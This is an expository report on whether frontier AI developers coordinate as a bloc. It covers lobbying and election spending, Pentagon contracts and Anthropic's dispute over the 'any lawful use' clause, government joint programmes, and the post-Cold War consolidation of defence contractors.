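The EU also prohibits "one or more" companies from abusing a dominant position. Companies can hold such a position jointly, even without an agreement, if the market's structure leads them to act as one. Courts have used the Airtours conditions to judge whether they do. Joint dominance is lawful in itself, so the Commission would have to show an abuse, such as shutting out a smaller developer. In theory, this prohibition could apply to companies that coordinate tacitly and would fall outside section 1 of the Sherman Act, but the Commission has rarely brought such cases.

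## Lobbying and election spending

American law gives rivals far more freedom to coordinate on politics than on prices or research schedules. The frontier developers want similar laws on copyright and data centres. But they disagree about how to regulate AI itself, and in the 2026 elections Anthropic and the president of OpenAI financed opposing political networks.

### Why a few large firms can organise easily

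A law that favours an industry helps every firm in it, including those that did nothing to get it passed. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that this tempts each firm to leave the lobbying to others, and that the problem gets worse as the number of firms grows. If a law is worth B to the whole industry, a firm that receives a share s of the benefit will pay the full lobbying cost c by itself when

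$$sB > c$$

Suppose a law is worth $100 million to an industry and the campaign for it costs $10 million. With four equal firms, each gains $25 million, so any one of them would pay for the campaign alone if it had to. With 100 equal firms, each gains only $1 million, so none would pay for it alone. They could split the bill, but each would do better by letting the other 99 pay.

On this argument, four or five large AI developers should find it easy to organise. But *Competition and political organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2012), which used federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001 to study US trade policy, found that firms in concentrated industries tended to lobby alone, while firms in competitive ones relied more on trade associations. Across 286 sectors, individual firms did 67% of the lobbying on average, and 96% in the median sector.

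However, the link with concentration is weak. Because firms in many sectors did all their lobbying alone, Bombardini and Trebbi estimated an underlying tendency to lobby alone that can exceed 100%. When the four largest firms' share of output was 10 percentage points higher, this tendency was 7 points higher, but the observed share of solo lobbying was only about 1.4 points higher. Both figures roughly halve after accounting for other features of the sector, including how easily customers can swap one product for another.

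Their explanation is that a firm with a distinctive product can lobby for a tariff on competing imports and then raise its price. A firm whose customers could easily switch to another domestic product would rather have a tariff that raises every price. By the same logic, AI developers would lobby together for benefits that none can get alone, such as lighter rules for all models, and separately for benefits that suit one company, such as a government contract.

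Developers that lobby separately could still be a bloc if they all ask Congress for the same law. On Olson's reasoning, a large firm may pay by itself to lobby for a law that helps its rivals too, so solo lobbying doesn't show that firms want different things.

### What competitors may ask for together

The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not stop competitors from lobbying together for a law, even when they want it to hurt their rivals. The railways in that case had campaigned against trucking companies, passed off their own publicity as the views of independent groups, and persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks.

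*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying government officials. Large coal companies and the miners' union had persuaded the labour secretary to set a higher minimum wage, which small mines struggled to pay, for companies selling coal to a federal power authority. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, AI developers can jointly lobby for a licensing scheme that small competitors can't afford, a compulsory slowdown, or an antitrust exemption.

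The doctrine protects only genuine attempts to influence a government. Companies lose the protection if they file baseless objections just to delay a rival and run up its costs. They also can't rely on it if they pack the meeting of a private standards body, as the steel pipe makers did in *Allied Tube*.

Companies cannot legally use a boycott to force a government to act. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal. AI developers could campaign together for a law to slow development, but they would take a serious legal risk if they agreed to withhold new models until Congress passed it.

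Political activity is still the safest way for rival developers to coordinate, because jointly petitioning the government is lawful. But a lobbying campaign also gives their executives a reason to meet, and the legal protection for petitioning would not cover a side agreement on prices or release dates.

### Lobbying in Washington

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

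The specialist AI companies spend much less than the technology giants. Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, records for both (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*). They broke those records in the second quarter, with $1.97 million and $1.2 million (The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Google spent $3.6 million in the third quarter of 2025. The giants also lobby on issues like taxes, trade and online safety, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI policy (Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

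Issue One (2026), a political reform group, counted 324 lobbyists working for Google's parent company, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. That is a large number however the companies divide the lobbyists' time.

Some developers also lobby through trade associations. Incompas, whose members included Google and Meta, pushed in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Chamber of Progress, which counts Google among its corporate backers, opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 53. Anthropic opposed the ban and supported SB 53. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from a budget bill, although President Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

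### Where the developers agree

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The table compares the developers' positions on these laws and five other issues. Most of the positions date from 2025, but those on a federal safety framework are from 2026.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
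|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws | For | Against the ten-year ban; wanted a federal transparency standard | For | For, through Incompas |
| SB 53 | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count | Endorsed it | A trade group it backs opposed it | Called it a positive step after it passed |
| RAISE Act | Welcomed it | Welcomed it | No known position | The AI Alliance, which it co-founded, opposed it |
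| Chip export controls | Keep them on China, ease them for allies | Tighten them | Reduce the burden on cloud companies | No known position |
| Training on copyrighted work | Lawful without permission | Lawful without permission | Lawful without permission | Lawful without permission |
| Data-centre permits | Faster | Faster | Faster | Faster |
| Federal safety framework | Industry standards body | Binding law, including limits on pace | Industry standards body | Reportedly opposed a standards body |

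The four companies clearly agree on only two issues, copyright and permits. Each wants to train on books and articles without paying for every one, and each needs electricity and somewhere to put its chips. They could reach these positions without consulting one another, but an author seeking payment or a town resisting a data centre still faces the same demand from all of them. The developers are therefore a bloc on these two issues.

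Frontier AI developers disagree on rules for AI models. Stigler expected rivals to find common ground easily on favourable legislation, but they must first agree on what is favourable. Anthropic believes that unregulated AI could be catastrophic, and it already follows many practices that state laws require. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, critics say Anthropic promotes policies that would benefit itself. Both could be true, since a company can sincerely want a rule that costs its rivals more.

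Google and Anthropic also have different commercial interests in chip export rules. Strict rules cost Google business because it rents computing capacity to customers around the world, which Anthropic doesn't do.

### Two campaign networks

The dispute over state laws also produced two rival networks of super PACs, American campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

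| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal ban on state rules |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, at least $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections |
| Total it says it raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |

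Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. NOTUS (2026) also lists the AI search company Perplexity among the network's main donors. The totals come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Anthropic gave its money to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the second network, in two equal parts in February and July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money for backing candidates. Anthropic (2026) later said that the group could use neither gift to influence an election. The restriction may matter little in practice, because using Anthropic's money for policy work would leave the group more of its other donors' money for elections.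 Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a Public First super PAC that can spend it on candidates (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*).

Donors from the same company did not always support the same side. Brockman's donations were personal, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic funded Dream NYC, an ally of Public First. Those OpenAI employees were therefore funding opposition to their own president's network. Meta kept its political spending separate from both networks.

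OpenAI and Anthropic share several investors, so the fight is also evidence against the idea that shared investors make rivals less aggressive toward each other.

The networks' biggest clash was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries.

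Leading the Future had defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The defeat may still have scared other legislators, since few of them could expect $15 million in help if the group targeted them next.

### The November 2026 midterms

Before November, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries and only one lost, according to a tally posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A campaign group can get a high success rate like this by choosing safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

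AI groups mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to such races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two other competitive races that the network entered, in Montana and North Carolina, and it lost both.

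Public First did better, but only with its Democratic candidates, who won. Most of its Republicans lost. The networks also backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

The candidates' party explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, so almost any group that backed Republicans in close races would have done badly. Two smaller groups that campaigned against candidates they saw as friendly to the AI industry succeeded in all 11 of their races, but most of the candidates they opposed were Republicans.

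AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million over the whole election cycle, according to a count cited by Gage. Groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, more than the $27.9 million spent by Leading the Future's side, which wanted light regulation. Elon Musk, who owns one of the developers, spent nearly half a billion dollars during the cycle and got almost nothing in return, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). That is around six times as much as all the AI super PACs spent together.

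Data centres are a better test of the industry's combined power, because all the developers want to build them quickly. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. A developer can build somewhere else if one town refuses, but many refusals together could limit construction. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity.

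Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests like these. But he expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money, and predicts that in early 2027 they will pass a strong law on frontier AI, which President Trump would still have to sign. The law would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and would override fewer state laws than the industry wants.

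The companies can still influence legislation after losing elections. Lawmakers will need technical help to decide which models a law covers and what counts as an adequate test, and the developers employ many of the people who can provide it. Hashim also expects the companies to tone down their opposition to regulation. If they all accept a federal law, they may agree on its details more easily than they did on whether to have one.

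## Government contracts and joint programmes

The US government both regulates the frontier developers and buys from them. A large buyer can push several sellers towards the same terms even if the sellers never talk to each other. The Pentagon tried this in early 2026, and Anthropic refused the terms.

### The contracts

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military and office work. Bowden (2025) reports in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* that all four awards last two years.

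A ceiling is the most the government can spend under a contract. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but actual spending may be far lower. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1% of the company's ceiling, according to the award notice. Even if the Pentagon spent up to OpenAI's full ceiling, the resulting $100 million a year would be less than 1% of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025.

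More than 400 pages of contract documents became public after a lawsuit by the news site The Intercept. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes prototypes, for uses from logistics to "warfighting", that later became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. Many of the documents are heavily redacted, and only OpenAI's include a contract for classified work.

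Civilian agencies got the same companies' products for almost nothing. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, announced introductory offers from OpenAI and Anthropic at $1 each, then from Google at 47 cents and xAI at 42 cents. The companies were competing for future customers, since an agency that builds its work around one model may later pay full price for it.

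| Developer | Position at the Pentagon by autumn 2026 | Civilian offer from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excluded, with most classified work moved elsewhere | $1, for all three branches of government |
| Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil since December 2025 | 47 cents per agency, through 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil since August 2026, and on Maven | $1 per agency, for one year |
| xAI | Grok on GenAI.mil since August 2026, and on Maven | 42 cents per agency, for 18 months |

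GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work, open to more than 3 million people. Maven is a military intelligence and targeting system run by the software company Palantir. The dates for the portal come from Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic's original award still formally exists. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. But government lawyers argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

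### How one buyer can align several sellers

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, several rivals each deal separately with one central party, and those dealings bring their conduct into line. In *Interstate Circuit*, the hub was a cinema chain and the spokes were eight film distributors. Lawyers call an agreement among the spokes the rim. If four developers each accept a customer's standard contract without a rim, each has an agreement only with the customer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act then gives little reason to object, even though the four developers are a bloc on whatever the contract covers.

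The Pentagon's main tool is a standard "any lawful use" clause, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials on January 9, 2026 to put into every contract for AI services. A developer that signs it gives up the right to forbid uses that the law allows. The Pentagon's demands can also extend to how a model behaves. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

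Security rules also push developers in the same direction. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok had to meet the same security level before joining GenAI.mil. For classified work, a company must also be approved and its staff must hold security clearances. Anthropic's approval took 18 months. These requirements mostly affect where a model runs and who can work on it, so they needn't change how a developer treats its other customers. But they are expensive to meet, and a company that has met them has more to lose by leaving government work.

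Secrecy gives the Pentagon an advantage over developers, because it knows what every developer has accepted while each developer may know only its own contract. Officials can therefore tell one company that its rivals have already agreed, and the company can't easily check. Hegseth made a similar argument to Anthropic's executives, telling them that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns.

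The government also has leverage outside its contracts. Developers need permits for data centres and power lines, and export policy determines which foreign customers they can serve. In June 2026, the government temporarily stopped Anthropic from offering its strongest models to foreign users. There is no public evidence that officials have traded permits or export approvals for particular contract terms, but a company that depends on them may still be reluctant to challenge the government.

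### Anthropic's refusal

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI kills without a human decision. The limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude or switch off a model it had delivered.

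In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of joining GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. For example, the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine millions of them into detailed profiles. The dispute was therefore largely about uses that are or might be legal.

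The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. Officials also worried about depending on a company that might object at a bad moment. After the US operation to capture Venezuela's president in January 2026, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role. The Pentagon took the question as a warning that Anthropic might cut off its software. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told officials that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

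On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and went further, declaring that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That would have covered the use of Anthropic's products in a defence contractor's accounting department, or a cloud company's whole relationship with Anthropic.

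OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and preserved human control of weapons where law or policy required it. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added more explicit language on surveillance. In a leaked memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic and OpenAI wanted similar limits, but OpenAI relied much more on existing law and policy to define them.

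Altman opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. If the Pentagon had agreed, the terms one company had negotiated would have become a common standard. That might have protected the other developers or made it harder for them to ask for more.

### Rival companies and their staff

Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court "in their personal capacities". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists their brief in the Washington case alongside briefs from former judges, retired military leaders and Catholic theologians. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI.

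OpenAI, Google and xAI do not appear on the Washington list as companies. Four technology trade associations filed a joint brief there, TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), and in California such associations said their members feared the government could treat them the same way. Rival developers may therefore have given Anthropic some indirect support. But none of them publicly made its own military work conditional on the government withdrawing the designation, which would have been the obvious way to act as a bloc.

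### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | District court, California, August 27 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C., September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a Pentagon procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
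| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and boycott unlawful, along with most of the agency bans | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, an official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin held that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

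The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority held that a developer that trains a model to decline certain tasks is manipulating it in a way that could deny the military use of the model. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

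The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Washington court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, which covers only adversaries. The courts disagree mainly about why the government acted. Lin stressed the attacks on Anthropic's public statements, while the Washington majority stressed the company's refusal to sign.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned about deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She added that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written by a trade association that supported Anthropic, extends this point to contractors generally. Because every developer controls how its next model behaves, whether a developer avoids designation under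 the majority's reading may depend mainly on whether the Pentagon finds its terms acceptable.

The government's case is stronger than its most extreme statements suggest. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of relying on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander can't renegotiate a contract during a battle. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why contractors should have to stop using Claude for non-military work.

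On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings favouring the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by November 20.

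### Two readings of the dispute

On one reading, the dispute shows that the developers are not a bloc against the state. The Pentagon punished the company that refused and gave its work to others. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Stigler's theory predicts roughly this outcome when a large buyer negotiates in private.

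In March the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, but replacing them took longer. Michael said that Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but he was not a neutral source, because he had written the memo that justified the designation. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, although the official mostly blamed the limits of the government's platform.

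The government also kept working with Anthropic where Claude offered something its rivals did not. The California order cites reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. A developer with a clear technical lead therefore has some power to refuse the government, but only that developer has it, and only until a rival catches up.

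The other reading is that the remaining suppliers will converge on the government's terms. A developer considering a refusal has to compare the value v of keeping its restriction with the revenue c from the contract and the loss L of any other business the government can take away. It refuses only if

$$v > c + L$$

Anthropic's award was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company feared that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If the penalties cost it $2 billion on top of the contract, refusing the Pentagon's terms would cost 21 times as much as losing the contract alone. Rival developers could see this and sign without the Pentagon having to threaten them.

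Lin's ruling has reduced the penalty, at least for now, by protecting Anthropic's ordinary commercial business, but contractors still can't use Claude in the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic's valuation also rose during the dispute. The Washington court declined to suspend the exclusion in April, but it noted signs that Anthropic's refusal had helped the company commercially. The order is reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Some customers evidently like a developer that turns down work, which offsets part of the loss.

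These two readings are compatible. The developers did not act together against the government, but those that kept their military contracts could still become a bloc on its side. The only evidence of such a bloc so far is the Pentagon's standard clause and the companies' willingness to replace Anthropic. OpenAI says it kept some of the limits Anthropic wanted, and the clause does not require a developer to change its rules for other customers.

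Michael wants several suppliers because the leading model changes so often, and he considers the Pentagon's earlier reliance on one a mistake. This policy supports competition on quality and price. It also lets the Pentagon move work from a company that objects to one that doesn't, which weakens every supplier's bargaining position and can discourage objections.

### Joint programmes

Several government-backed programmes involve more than one AI developer, but few of them make the developers work together.

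Stargate, which President Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, is a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The initial investors were OpenAI, SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The money was private, although Trump promised to help the project get electricity. The project ties OpenAI closely to its investors and suppliers, but it includes no other frontier developer. It may well have made OpenAI's rivals build faster.

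The Genesis Mission is an Energy Department programme to speed up science by connecting AI models with the data and supercomputers of the national laboratories. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and in December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Each signed its own agreement with the department, making the programme another hub-and-spoke arrangement. A shared scientific platform could eventually require common formats and methods, but these would reveal little about the companies' plans for their next models.

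A developer's dispute with one agency can disrupt its work with others. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon affected its work with the Energy Department, whose nuclear weapons agency told the company to stop work after Trump's order. Judge Lin later ruled the department's action unlawful.

The government also arranges safety testing mainly through separate agreements with each developer. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can compare the two companies' models without sharing one company's results with the other. If it uses the same tests for both, the companies have a reason to train their models to similar standards, which may be good for safety and requires no contact between them.

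A government programme with a single developer can still lead to cooperation among rivals. In 2025, under a contract with one agency, Anthropic worked with the government's nuclear weapons specialists on a tool that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. It then said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

| Programme | Arrangement among frontier developers |
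|---|---|
| Pentagon awards and GenAI.mil | Separate contracts with a common customer |
| Civilian agency offers | Separate offers in competition with each other |
| Stargate | One developer working with investors and suppliers |
| Genesis Mission | Separate agreements around a shared platform |
| CAISI testing | Separate agreements with a common tester |
| White House accord | Regular joint meetings on safety standards |

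Only the accord commits the developers to meet. The other programmes could align the developers' conduct through the government, without giving them a place to negotiate with each other.

### A government stake in OpenAI

News reports in July 2026 suggested that the US government might become a shareholder in OpenAI. Such reports are much weaker evidence than a signed deal, and the government is not among OpenAI's known major investors. But the idea is plausible, because in August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

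A similar stake in OpenAI would give the government little financial incentive to favour the company. If the government owned 10% and moved a contract worth $100 million in profit from Anthropic to OpenAI, it would gain $10 million, a trivial amount in the federal budget. The larger risk is that officials would favour a company whose success they had publicly tied to their own, or would learn its plans while also regulating its rivals.

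A government stake in one developer would probably divide the companies, because the others would suspect the government of favouring that developer with contracts and permits. Stakes in all of them would make the government a common owner, like the investors that already hold shares in several developers. But the government would also be their customer and regulator, so it could influence them without shareholder votes.

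## The consolidation of US defence contractors after the Cold War

In 1993 Pentagon officials urged rival weapons makers to merge, and by the end of 1997 many of the largest had done so. The same companies also shared work without merging, which makes them a closer precedent for coordination among AI developers than if they had only merged.

### The dinner and the mergers

American defence spending grew by 40% between 1980 and 1985, then began to fall as the Cold War wound down. According to Mullins (2025) in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, it fell by 17% under President George H. W. Bush, and President Clinton's budget for 1994 then cut it by almost 8% in real terms.

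In 1993 Clinton's defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 industry leaders to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran the contractor Martin Marietta, recalls in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that when he asked Aspin why they were there, Aspin told him he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it. Perry then showed a graph indicating that the industry had more companies than the budget could support. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged the companies to merge to save on overheads. Augustine named the evening the Last Supper.

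Defense News' *30 years William Perry reshaping the industry* (2016) calls Perry's message an ultimatum, but he did not order mergers or choose which companies would survive. The Pentagon offered to reimburse some restructuring costs, such as the cost of closing a duplicate factory, in the hope of paying lower overheads on later contracts. Because restructuring meant cutting jobs, the policy became known as "payoffs for layoffs".

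Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defence business of Texas Instruments. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counts 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors before the consolidation and five after it: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. A prime contractor deals directly with the government and manages the subcontractors. The report also counts the American suppliers of particular weapons:

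| Category | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, found that the five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000. More than two-thirds of spending in 2000 still went to other companies, so the consolidation was less complete than "51 to 5" suggests. It mattered most for complex weapons, but the Pentagon also buys fuel, buildings and office services.

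The dinner may not have caused the mergers. Mullins points out that a senior Pentagon official had told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. She also cites Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield, who concluded that the industry would have consolidated without the Pentagon's explicit approval. Nayantara Hensel had earlier found that defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending.

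The timing is consistent with some government influence. Contract spending had been falling since the mid-1980s, yet the top five contractors' share stayed roughly constant for nine years and began to climb only in 1994. The dinner and the reimbursements could explain the delay, but so could the merger boom in the rest of the economy. Perry probably sped up the consolidation and made it easier for mergers to win antitrust approval.

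### The merger the government stopped

In July 1997 Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman for about $11.6 billion. The government sued to block the deal in March 1998, with the Pentagon's support. It was the largest merger that federal officials had challenged up to then, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Goes to Court to Block Lockheed Martin's Purchase* (1998). The combined company would have received nearly 28% of the Pentagon's budget for procurement and research.

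The Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* alleged that by acquiring Northrop, Lockheed would gain a monopoly in five products, including airborne early warning radar, and that the number of companies able to build advanced combat aircraft would fall from three to two. Northrop also owned Logicon, which evaluated Lockheed's warship systems for the Navy, so Lockheed would have been evaluating its own work.

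CNN Money's *Lockheed calls off merger* (1998) reported that Lockheed offered to sell up to $1 billion of assets, but this did not persuade the government, and the companies abandoned the deal that July. The Pentagon had gone from encouraging mergers to opposing one in less than five years, and by then it had far fewer suppliers.

### Competition, contracts and cost

Carril and Duggan studied how the four completed mergers affected the way the Pentagon buys. They relied on the fact that the same merger affected some products much more than others. Comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would have been misleading, because a company may dominate a market by being better than its rivals.

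If two companies with market shares of a and b per cent merge, and nothing else changes, the HHI rises by

$$(a+b)^2-a^2-b^2=2ab$$

Before their merger, Lockheed had 21.62% of the Pentagon's spending on guided missiles and Martin Marietta had 4.86%, so the expected rise in concentration was about 210 points. In the category for guns and other weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.68% but Lockheed had only 0.02%, so the expected rise was less than one point. Carril and Duggan calculated these figures for 97 types of goods and services, using 4.3 million contract records from 1985 to 2001. They then checked whether buying practices changed more where the mergers should have raised concentration more.

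A merger of two companies that each hold 10% of a market, which adds 200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, raised the share of contract money awarded without competition or after a single bid by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It also raised the share spent through cost-plus contracts by about 5 points, from an average of 15%. A cost-plus contract reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so the government pays for most overruns, which the contractor would bear under a fixed-price contract.

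Carril and Duggan tested whether companies were merging in markets where officials already planned to hold fewer competitions, using the blocked Lockheed–Northrop deal as a placebo. Markets that the deal would have affected showed no similar changes. They also repeated the analysis with randomly invented mergers. About 4% of these produced a result as strong as the real one for competition, and about 8% did for contract type, so the finding on contract type is less certain.

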